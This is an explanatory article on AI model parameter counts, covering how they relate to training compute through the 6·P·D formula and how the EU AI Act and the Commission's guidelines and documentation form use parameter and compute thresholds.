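# Parameter count as a criterion in AI regulation and model documentation

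## What a parameter count measures and how it relates to training compute

A parameter is a number in an AI model that is set during training, and a parameter count is how many of these numbers the model has. It is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters. Developers know the figure and often publish it, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written it into rules about which models need oversight and what their makers must disclose. Most binding thresholds, though, are based on training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. For one large class of language models, a short formula relates parameter count to training compute.

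### Counting parameters

Take a network that guesses the rent of a flat from its floor area and its distance from the centre of town. The two inputs go to three units in the middle. Each unit multiplies the area by one number and the distance by another, adds the results, and then adds a third number of its own. That makes nine numbers. A final unit takes the three results, multiplies each by a number, sums them and adds one more, which makes another four. So the network has 13 parameters. Nine are weights, the multipliers on the connections, and four are biases, the numbers that each unit adds at the end. (A fixed rule such as "turn negatives into zero" usually sits between the middle and the end. Training never changes that rule, so it adds nothing to the count.)

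At the start, all 13 numbers are random and the guesses are useless. The developer then feeds in flats with known rents, and the software repeatedly adjusts each number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes AI models in general as a large number of numeric values (the parameters), arranged in a certain way (the architecture), with the values adapting as the model is exposed to data. The architecture alone determines the parameter count. Because the count is 13 both before and after training, it doesn't show how much the network has learned.

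Most large language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers that process each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for counting a transformer's parameters: roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. Four of the twelve come from attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different places in the text, and eight come from the simpler network that follows it. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the rule gives 12 · 48 · 1,600², or about 1.47 billion parameters, close to the usually quoted 1.5 billion.

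Anyone with access to a model's weight files can count its parameters directly instead of using the rule. *Metadata Parsing*, a documentation page from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains how to do this for one common file format. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, which lists the data type and shape of every block of numbers in the file. A block of 1,600 by 1,600, for example, holds 2.56 million values. Multiplying the dimensions of each block and adding the products gives the total, so there is no need to download the weights themselves. For BLOOM, an open-weight model (one whose parameters the public can download), the total is 176,247,271,424.

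Published parameter counts for the same model can differ. OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2, then acknowledged in the notes to its *GPT-2* code that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The figure now in use is 124 million, as in mathemakitten's *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*, an edit to the model's documentation on Hugging Face. The weight file holds 137,022,720 values because it also stores twelve fixed 1,024 by 1,024 grids, one per layer, which block each position from drawing on later text. The values in these grids are not parameters, since training doesn't change them. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embeddings, a lookup table that turns each item of the model's vocabulary into a list of numbers, so by their rule the same model has about 85 million parameters.

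The last of these discrepancies, whether to count embedding parameters, is a matter of convention. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) contrasts Kaplan's practice of excluding them with the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on the best balance of model size and data, which included them. The choice matters less as models grow. Excluding embeddings lowers the parameter count of the smallest GPT-2 by almost a third and that of the largest by about 5%.

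### Tokens, FLOP and active parameters

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Kaplan and colleagues' dataset had 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9·10^20 FLOP in a week.

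A model's total parameters are all those it contains, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. The two counts are practically the same in a dense model, which uses essentially all its parameters for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, usually through a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks.

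### Six FLOP per parameter per token

To produce one guess, each of the three middle units in the rent network does two multiplications and two additions, and the final unit does three of each. That is 18 operations for nine weights, or one multiplication and one addition per weight. In a large transformer, biases are a negligible share of the parameters, so a forward pass, the run from input to output, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

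Training adds a backward pass, in which the software compares the output with the right answer and works the error back through the network, layer by layer. It does two calculations for each weight. To find how the weight should change, it multiplies the error at the weight's output by the number that came in at its input, and adds the product to a running sum over the training data. To find how much error belongs to the previous layer, it multiplies the same error by the weight and adds the result to the products from neighbouring weights. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass.

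*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, has the same derivation in matrix form. For a layer with *n* parameters the forward product costs 2*n* FLOP, the product that carries the error back costs 2*n*, and the product that yields the changes to the weights costs 2*n*, which makes 6*n* per token. Summing over all the layers of a dense model and all the tokens in training gives

C ≈ 6 · P · D

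where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A token that passes through training twice counts twice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked case, an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 · (3.8·10^9) · (3.3·10^12) ≈ 7.5·10^22 FLOP

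A single A100 would need about 400 weeks for that at its full rated speed, or about 800 weeks at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes elsewhere in the same annex.

The formula also shows how loosely parameter count and training compute can be related. The table compares three of the Commission's anonymous examples with GPT-3, whose figures come from OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

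| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3.1·10^23 |
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5·10^22 |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3·10^23 |
| Commission's Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7·10^23 |

Model E has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more compute to train, because its developer used 120 times as many tokens. Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters but also took more compute to train than Model A. A regulator who knows only a model's parameter count cannot work out its training compute, and an estimate can be off by a factor of a hundred.

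### Where the approximation loosens

The formula counts multiplications by weights and ignores the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues ignore this computation when the model's width is well above one twelfth of its context length, the number of tokens it takes in at once. For the largest GPT-2, with a context of 1,024 tokens, the omitted part is about 5% of the forward pass. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper also leaves it out because it is typically under 10% of the total for the models considered. Models that train on very long texts can fail the condition. The European Commission restates the condition in a footnote with the number of parameters in place of the width. This looks like a mistake, because a model with a billion parameters would then meet the condition even with a context of a million tokens.

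This kind of accounting can be very accurate. *TESSERA v2* uses a formula that applies the 6*n* rule to each part of the model and adds a term for the training objective. When checked against software that counts operations as they run, the formula agreed to within 2%. But the sequences in that check were very short, which makes the compute used by attention easier to estimate.

P must also count only the parameters each token uses. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines P as active parameters and justifies using the formula for its own models because they are dense. The older GPT-3 paper counts 3 FLOP per parameter per token for Google's T5 models instead of 6, because each token passes through only one of the models' two halves. For the version with 11 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3·10^22 FLOP. Using the total parameter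 count in 6 · P · D would have doubled that figure.

The figure of six FLOP per parameter per token also assumes ordinary training, on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and is then updated based on a score for each one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts a forward pass for writing the answers, another for running them through a fixed reference model, and the usual six FLOP for the update, for a total of 10 FLOP per parameter per token if the reference model is the same size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses six for the same kind of training. Both counts are defensible, so someone has to decide which operations count toward a threshold in FLOP.

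### The two tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two tiers of rules for AI models. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, which *Article 3* in the European Commission's text defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under *Article 53*, providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also give information to downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on someone else's model), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The upper tier covers systemic-risk models, whose providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Under *Article 51*, a model is in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities",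 which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider can contest the classification. By the 6 · P · D formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters would cross that threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for both tiers have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

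The presumption is based on cumulative compute, which covers more than the formula does. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute for safety testing is excluded. Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. One such method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, speed and utilisation, so it doesn't require a parameter count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually adds little compute and many different companies may repeat it.

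A law can use the parameter count in three ways without giving it a threshold of its own. It can use the count to help define what the law covers. Recital 98 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives a billion parameters as a sign of a general-purpose model, and the Commission later converted this into a compute figure. A law can also require developers to disclose the count, as the AI Act does in its documentation rules. Finally, it can make the count one factor in an official's decision. The number of parameters is the first criterion in Annex XIII of the Act, which the Commission must take into account when it considers designating a model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the annex as *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

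## One billion parameters as the EU's mark of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without using a number. The model must display "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks, and be able to be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that their developers use only for research or prototyping before any release. A company with a small language model may struggle to tell whether the Act covers the model, because the article doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be.

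Under Recital 98, the number of parameters is one possible sign of generality, and "models with at least a billion of parameters" should count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. (In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. A language model predicts the next token of a text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token.) This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model with 900 million parameters can still be general-purpose. A billion parameters alone are not enough to meet it, since the recital also requires a large amount of data. The recital doesn't specify how much, as the AI Office noted in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document from April 2025.

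EU legislators must give reasons for a law in its recitals, which have less force than its articles. The EU's Court of Justice consults recitals when the meaning of an article is unclear. But it held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule, and in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. So a provider whose two-billion-parameter model can only transcribe speech may rely on Article 3(63) and disregard the recital's one-billion-parameter figure. A regulator can still cite the recital as evidence of what the legislators meant by generality.

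### The draft threshold of 10^22 FLOP

The working document was the basis for a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. In the document, the AI Office considered and rejected other ways to make the definition usable. It could not list the tasks that make a model general, because such models have too many uses. It considered benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, "still too immature" to classify models reliably. The office also wanted a criterion that small companies could check for themselves.

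The AI Office chose a threshold based on training compute, a single figure that reflects both of the recital's criteria, parameter count and amount of training data. A parameter count is very easy to check, but it covers only the first criterion, so the AI Office would have needed a second threshold for data.

To set a compute threshold, the AI Office estimated how much compute had been used to train four models with roughly a billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 3·10^21 to 1.2·10^23 FLOP, a factor of 40, and the AI Office concluded that about 10^22 FLOP was typical. Under the draft, it would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, and not general-purpose if trained with less. Evidence could overturn either presumption.

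### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The final guidelines of July 2025 have a different figure and a somewhat different list of abilities. Under this "indicative criterion", the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (written or spoken), images from text, or video from text.

In paragraph 16, the Commission gives the same reason for using compute as in the draft. Compute combines parameters and training examples in a number that providers can estimate fairly easily, so one threshold covers both. The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but calls it the most suitable approach for now. It argues separately that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings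 such a wide range of abilities. It regards image and video generators as narrower, but flexible enough to include.

The tenfold rise came from a change in the sample of models. The Commission dropped two of the draft's four models, one with 1.1 billion parameters and 2·10^22 FLOP and one with a billion parameters and 3·10^21 FLOP. It explained in a footnote that academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It kept the other two and added six more, all above 10^23 FLOP.

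An obvious objection is that a model's abilities don't depend on who trained it. The 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on three trillion tokens, ten times as many as GPT-3. It seems to fit recital 98's description of a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, yet its compute is only a fifth of the final threshold. An identical model trained and sold by a company would also fall below it. In the Commission's defence, the recital's "large amount of data" has to be large by some standard, and commercial practice in 2025 is a reasonable one because the Act regulates models on the market.

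Under the 6 · P · D formula, a dense language model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 FLOP, the final threshold, after about 17 trillion. In effect, the Commission supplied the data figure that the recital lacks, but that figure falls as the parameter count rises. A model with 10 billion parameters needs only 1.7 trillion tokens to cross the final threshold, and one with 600 million needs 28 trillion.

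The higher threshold covers fewer models than the draft would have, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* points out, but it still covers many. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had by then identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

The European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models also includes other compute, such as that used to generate private synthetic data.

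### The eight reference models

The Commission's final list describes eight models, labelled A to H, without naming them. All are language models except B, which generates images. The last two columns compare each model with the recital's parameter figure and the guidelines' compute figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens or chip time | Training compute (FLOP) | At least 1 billion parameters? | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
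|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5·10^22 | Yes | No |
| B | 1 billion | 200,000 hours on A100 chips | 10^23 | Yes | Borderline |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3·10^23 | No | Yes |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6·10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7·10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8·10^23 | Yes | Yes |
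| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5·10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 hours on H100 chips | 6.5·10^23 | Yes | Yes |

The median is about 1.5·10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is a round number near the bottom of the list. The Commission describes the group as having "approximately one billion parameters", but the models range from 0.6 to 3.8 billion.

The estimates for B and H are uncertain because the Commission calculated them from chip hours, assuming 50% utilisation. This gives 1.08·10^23 FLOP for B, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. In the draft, B's estimate was 1.2·10^23 because the AI Office had assumed 56% utilisation. At 46%, B would fall below the threshold. H's figure is harder to believe. If a model with a billion parameters took 6.5·10^23 FLOP, the formula implies about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the table.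 Perhaps the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or some of the hours went on other work. Without H the median would still be 1.5·10^23, so the threshold doesn't depend on H.

G raises a different problem because its 10 trillion training tokens are 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times. Each repetition adds compute but no new data, and 61 billion tokens is about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The compute test treats G as having the "large amount of data" that recital 98 requires, although whether it had that much is debatable.

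### Where the two tests disagree

Model A has the most parameters in the table, 3.8 billion, and the least compute. Its parameter count is almost four times the recital's mark, but it falls short of the compute mark. Model C has the fewest parameters and misses the parameter mark, but it passes the compute mark because its developer used 11 times as many training tokens as Model A's. Which of the two a regulator would count as a general-purpose model therefore depends on whether it applies the parameter figure or the compute figure.

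Only A is hard to reconcile with the recital. Recital 98 makes a billion parameters a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so a model as small as C can still be general-purpose. But A appears to meet the recital's condition in full, unless 3.3 trillion tokens is not a large amount of data, and the Commission's criterion still suggests excluding it. The Commission could answer that its data standard has changed since the legislators wrote the recital, or that A is one of the exceptions it allows for. It doesn't discuss the case. It also published no results on what A and C can do, so its list can't show which test classifies them better.

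The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, which matters for models this close to the threshold. If A's estimate were 30% too low, its compute would still be just short of the threshold, at 9.75·10^22 FLOP. If C's estimate were 30% too high, its compute would fall below the threshold.

The formula can introduce a larger error than that, because it leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens. For example, a transformer with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' method of counting, the ratio of omitted computation to the computation included in 6 · P · D is the context length divided by 12 times the width, or a third with a context of 8,192 tokens. A provider that estimated 8·10^22 FLOP for this model with the formula would have used about 1.07·10^23 and crossed the threshold without knowing it. The provider could not have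 learned this from the Commission's footnote on when the formula is safe, because the footnote mistakenly refers to parameter count instead of width, as did the April draft.

Parameter count also can't show how much one company has changed another's model, because fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, usually leaves the count the same. The European Commission again uses compute. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, which for Model E would be about 1.2·10^23 FLOP. The draft set a fixed figure of 3·10^21 FLOP, a third of its own compute threshold.

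### Exceptions in both directions

Paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows for models that "exceptionally" don't fit the criterion. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it has that generality and can perform such a range.

Most of the European Commission's examples concern narrow models trained with a lot of compute. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text and uses ten times the threshold compute, but the Act's general-purpose rules don't apply to it if transcription is all it does well. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only read text aloud, compose songs or produce sound effects. Chess and weather models don't meet the criterion, however much compute is used to train them, because they don't generate language or turn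 text into images or video.

Two of the Commission's examples don't fit the final criterion, which covers image generation only from text. The Commission writes that models for sharpening images or repairing damaged ones meet the criterion because they generate images. It probably carried this reasoning over from the draft, which covered image generation of any kind and contained a nearly identical example about sharpening. The mismatch doesn't change the outcome, because the Commission treats both kinds of model as too narrow to be general-purpose.

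The Commission gives less guidance to providers whose models are below the threshold. Its draft had one example of a model that would count as general-purpose despite missing the criterion. That model generated only speech but, according to benchmarks, could do about as much as a general-purpose text model. The final criterion covers speech, so the model would now meet it, and the Commission didn't replace the example. The one language model below the threshold in the final examples, with 10^22 FLOP, can't perform a wide range of tasks, so it isn't general-purpose on either ground. The provider of a model like Model A has to judge for itself how much ability is exceptional, though the Commission has said it may use benchmarks for this in future.

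The final text also drops the draft's example of a model trained only on code, which could escape the presumption because it could competently do just one kind of task. A footnote now specifies that "text" includes code. A coding model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP therefore meets the criterion, and its provider can no longer cite the draft's example to argue that coding is narrow.

Lawyers differ on how strong the criterion is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions, notes that the Commission no longer speaks of presumptions. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* says the criterion still acts like a rebuttable presumption. Orrick is right about the wording, and the change makes legal sense, because the presumption at 10^25 FLOP is in an article of the Act and this one would have existed only in guidance. The difference may be small for a provider.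 The Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation, so a company with a large but narrow model should expect to have to explain why the model is narrow.

### Status since July 2025

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the Commission published them in July 2025, they were formally still a draft, to be adopted once translated, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers the text in all 24 EU languages under the original date of 18 July 2025, with no sign of a revised version.

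The threshold hasn't changed either. In April 2026 the European Commission's question-and-answer page still gave 10^23 FLOP, with the caveat that this is "not an absolute rule". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of July, after the Digital Omnibus regulation had amended the Act.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when technology or the market makes it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It chose the threshold of 10^23 FLOP because that was the typical training compute for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data at the time. If training runs for small models keep getting longer, a review that used the same method would raise the threshold and release some models from the rules, even though they would be no less capable than before.

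Providers of models near the threshold now have more reason to care whether those models count as general-purpose, because the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent such providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

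## The parameter count in the EU's required technical documentation

Once a model counts as general-purpose, its provider must record its parameter count. Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires two sets of documents for every such model. Under point (a), the provider draws up technical documentation on the model, its training and testing, and the results of its evaluation. The provider must give this to the AI Office and the national authorities that enforce the Act only if they request it. Under point (b), the provider gives downstream providers a second set of documents, so that they understand what the model can and can't do and can meet their own obligations under the Act. In the European Commission's text of the article, only point (b) has a reservation for trade secrets and other confidential business information.

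### The same item in two annexes

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the list for the authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* has the list for downstream providers. Both lists include "the architecture and number of parameters". Annex XI also covers the number of data points, the training compute, the training time and the model's energy consumption. Annex XII omits those four items and, on training, requires only the type and origin of the data and the provider's curation methods.

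Neither annex defines "number of parameters". Developers differ on whether to include embeddings, and a sparse model has both a total and an active parameter count, so a provider relying on the annexes alone could justify more than one figure. Annex XI requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The provider of a small model can therefore write less, but this makes little difference to the parameter count, which is a single number.

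The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, left this wording unchanged. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Annexes I and VIII and adds an Annex XIV, but does not change Annexes XI and XII. Both still contain the parameter item in the marked-up version of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

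The Commission could change the item without a new law, because Article 53(6) lets it amend both annexes by delegated act as technology develops. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months.

### One exact figure and eight bands

In July 2025 the European Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help providers comply. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to documenting every item listed in the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, though they may use their own format. The form combines the contents of Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, and has three columns of boxes showing who receives each item.

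The entry for parameters is titled "Total model size". For the AI Office, the provider records the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures (the form's example is 7.3·10^10). For national authorities and downstream providers, the provider ticks one of eight bands: 1 to 500 million, 500 million to 5 billion, 5 to 15 billion, 15 to 50 billion, 50 to 100 billion, 100 to 500 billion, 500 billion to a trillion, or more than a trillion.

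The annexes don't specify whether to report the total or the active parameter count, but the form specifies the total. It has no instruction about embedding parameters, though "total" suggests that they are included.

Two significant figures are enough for most purposes, since rounding to them never shifts a count by more than 5%. BLOOM's 176,247,271,424 parameters, for example, become 1.8·10^11. The bands are much coarser. The eight models behind the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, and all of them fall in the band from 500 million to 5 billion. Recital 98's mark of a billion parameters is in the same band, so a national authority can't tell from the band whether a model has reached a billion.

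The form handles other measures of scale in a similar way, but downstream providers receive none of them.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total, to two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
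| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | To two significant figures | To two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | To two significant figures | To two significant figures | Nothing |

Downstream providers should receive their part of the form without having to request it. A national authority must make its request through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and limit it to what is strictly necessary. The European Commission mainly has in mind a national authority checking a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, when one company built the system and another built the model.

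### What the recipients can work out

The AI Office gets enough information to check a provider's figures against one another. The form gives 73 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens as example figures. For a dense model with those figures, the 6 · P · D formula gives about 6.6·10^24 FLOP, which the AI Office could compare with the compute the provider reported. (The form's example for compute is 2.4·10^25 FLOP, nearly four times as much, but the examples aren't meant to describe a single model.) Providers must also explain how they measured or estimated their compute, so the AI Office can look for the cause of any mismatch.

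A national authority can make this check only roughly. For a dense model in the band from 100 to 500 billion parameters, trained on 3·10^13 tokens, the formula gives 1.8·10^25 to 9·10^25 FLOP. The order of magnitude that the provider reports doesn't always help. A model trained with 8·10^24 FLOP is below the threshold for systemic-risk models, but a provider that rounds to the nearest power of ten would enter 10^25. The form doesn't specify whether to round to the nearest power or round down.

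The parameter band is a downstream provider's main indication of a model's scale, but it is a weak one. The Commission's eight reference models fall in the same band, although the largest training run among them used almost nine times as much compute as the smallest. A new model with 175 billion parameters would also fall in the same band as GPT-3, which is now six years old.

Downstream providers get two items that can help them estimate a model's size. The maximum length of the input and output is a loose guide at best. The hardware needed to run the model is more informative, because a model with more parameters needs more memory. But the model's provider enters "N/A" for hardware if the model is available only over the internet, and customers who have the weight files to run it themselves can count the parameters directly.

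It's debatable how much a downstream provider loses by getting a band instead of an exact parameter count. Its documents are meant to explain what the model can do, and a company choosing a model for a medical chatbot would learn more about that from a day of testing than from the exact count. Training compute would tell it somewhat more than a band does, but Annex XII doesn't entitle downstream providers to that figure.

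Annex XII requires the "number" of parameters, and a band is not a number. The likeliest justification for giving only a band is the reservation for trade secrets in Article 53(1)(b). Under the Code, a downstream provider can request further information if it needs it to understand the model or to comply with the Act, and the signatory should normally answer within 14 days. That duty has the same reservation, so a signatory that regards its exact count as a trade secret could still refuse. Following the Code wouldn't fully protect the signatory in a dispute, because under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

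### No field for active parameters

The form has no entry for the number of parameters a model uses per token. A provider can mention a mixture-of-experts design under "Model architecture", which all three kinds of recipient see, but the recommended length there is 20 words and the example is "a transformer architecture". A sparse model and a dense one with the same total parameter count can therefore have the same entries for size and architecture.

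The figure for compute after training gives the authorities an indirect way to tell them apart. Providers report the FLOP needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Take a sparse model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token, and a dense model with the same total:

Sparse: 2 · (37·10^9) · 100,000 = 7.4·10^15 FLOP

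Dense: 2 · (671·10^9) · 100,000 ≈ 1.3·10^17 FLOP

The dense model needs about 18 times as much compute, although both providers would tick the band from 500 billion to a trillion parameters. An official who has the reported figure, 7.4·10^15, can divide it by twice the number of tokens to recover the 37 billion active parameters.

The Commission's form includes the compute a model uses after training because Annex XI requires providers to document the model's energy consumption, both in training and in later use. According to a footnote in the form, energy consumption in use depends on more than the model, so providers report only the part that depends on the model, its compute.

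National authorities receive only a band for the total parameter count, but they can often estimate the number from this compute figure, which they receive to two significant figures. For the dense model above, dividing 1.3·10^17 FLOP by 200,000 gives 650 billion parameters, within about 3% of the true total. For a sparse model, the calculation would give the active count rather than the total.

The method's result depends on the task the provider chooses. Generating 100,000 tokens as one long text takes more compute than generating a hundred texts of 1,000 tokens, because attention compares each new token with more earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' way of counting, attention in a dense transformer with a width of 8,192 adds about 100% to the compute for the single text and about 1% for the short ones. An official who ignored this would estimate about twice the real number of parameters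 from the single text. A provider might also estimate the FLOP from the running time and rated speed of its chips, which would inflate the figure unless the provider corrected for utilisation.

The form's examples show how far off the result can be. It gives 5.1·10^17 FLOP as a sample value and 100,000 generated tokens as a sample task, which together imply a model with about 2.6 trillion active parameters. Probably nobody intended the two examples to match, but an official who received them on a real form would have to find out whether the model was that large or the measurement was unusual.

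The AI Office can also estimate the number of active parameters by dividing the training compute by six times the number of training tokens. If the two models above each trained on 15 trillion tokens, the sparse one would take 3.3·10^24 FLOP and the dense one 6·10^25, and the division would give 37 billion for the sparse model and 671 billion for the dense one. This method fails when a developer trains on the same data many times, because the form records the size of the data set but not the number of passes. For the Commission's Model G, which was trained with 164 passes, the division gives about 410 billion active parameters, although the whole model has only 2.6 billion.

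Downstream providers receive no compute figures, so they cannot use either method. They depend on the model's provider to tell them that the design is sparse. Adding a line for active parameters to the documentation would be simpler for everyone, and providers of sparse models already know the number.

### The draft of March 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form, which already had the eight bands. It had one entry for the amount of data and one for training compute, both to two significant figures. The final July form keeps these entries for the AI Office and adds the rougher versions for national authorities.

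The draft also had a field for a detailed description of a systemic-risk model's architecture, including any departure from standard designs. That would have been the natural place to explain a sparse design and give the active parameter count for the models that matter most to regulators. The final form has no such field. The AI Office may still get a description of the architecture through the extra documentation for systemic-risk models, which the Code's chapter on safety and security now covers.

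Another draft field, titled "Relevance of different parameters", came from a second mention of parameters in Annex XI, which requires providers to describe their design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" here probably means settings that developers choose before training. If it meant the learned values, no provider could comply, because nobody can explain what each of 73 billion numbers contributes. The final form moves the phrase into a general entry on the training process, and the sample answer there supports this reading. It describes the training method and the number of passes over the data, and mentions the model's weights only to explain that they start out random.

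The drafters also shortened the time that providers must keep old versions of the documentation. In the final text, the period ends ten years after the model's release on the market, rather than ten years after its withdrawal as in the draft. The provider of a model that stays on the market for four years can therefore delete the records four years sooner.

### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open models from both sets of documents. The model must have a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, change and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the architecture and how to use the model. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) add the condition that the provider doesn't monetise the model. An open-weight model is therefore not automatically exempt, because its licence may restrict what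 people can do with the weights.

Regulators lose little information about the parameter count through the exemption, because the weight files reveal the total and the published architecture should show which parameters a sparse model uses for each token. The downstream provider of an exempt model can thus learn its exact size, while the customer of a closed model gets a range. Training compute and the amount of training data are harder to recover, because they don't appear in weight files and Annex XI doesn't require an exempt provider to record them. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

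The open-source exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, so their providers must document the parameter count for the AI Office even if the public can already download the parameters. The AI Office can also request the figures for data and compute, which is more useful.

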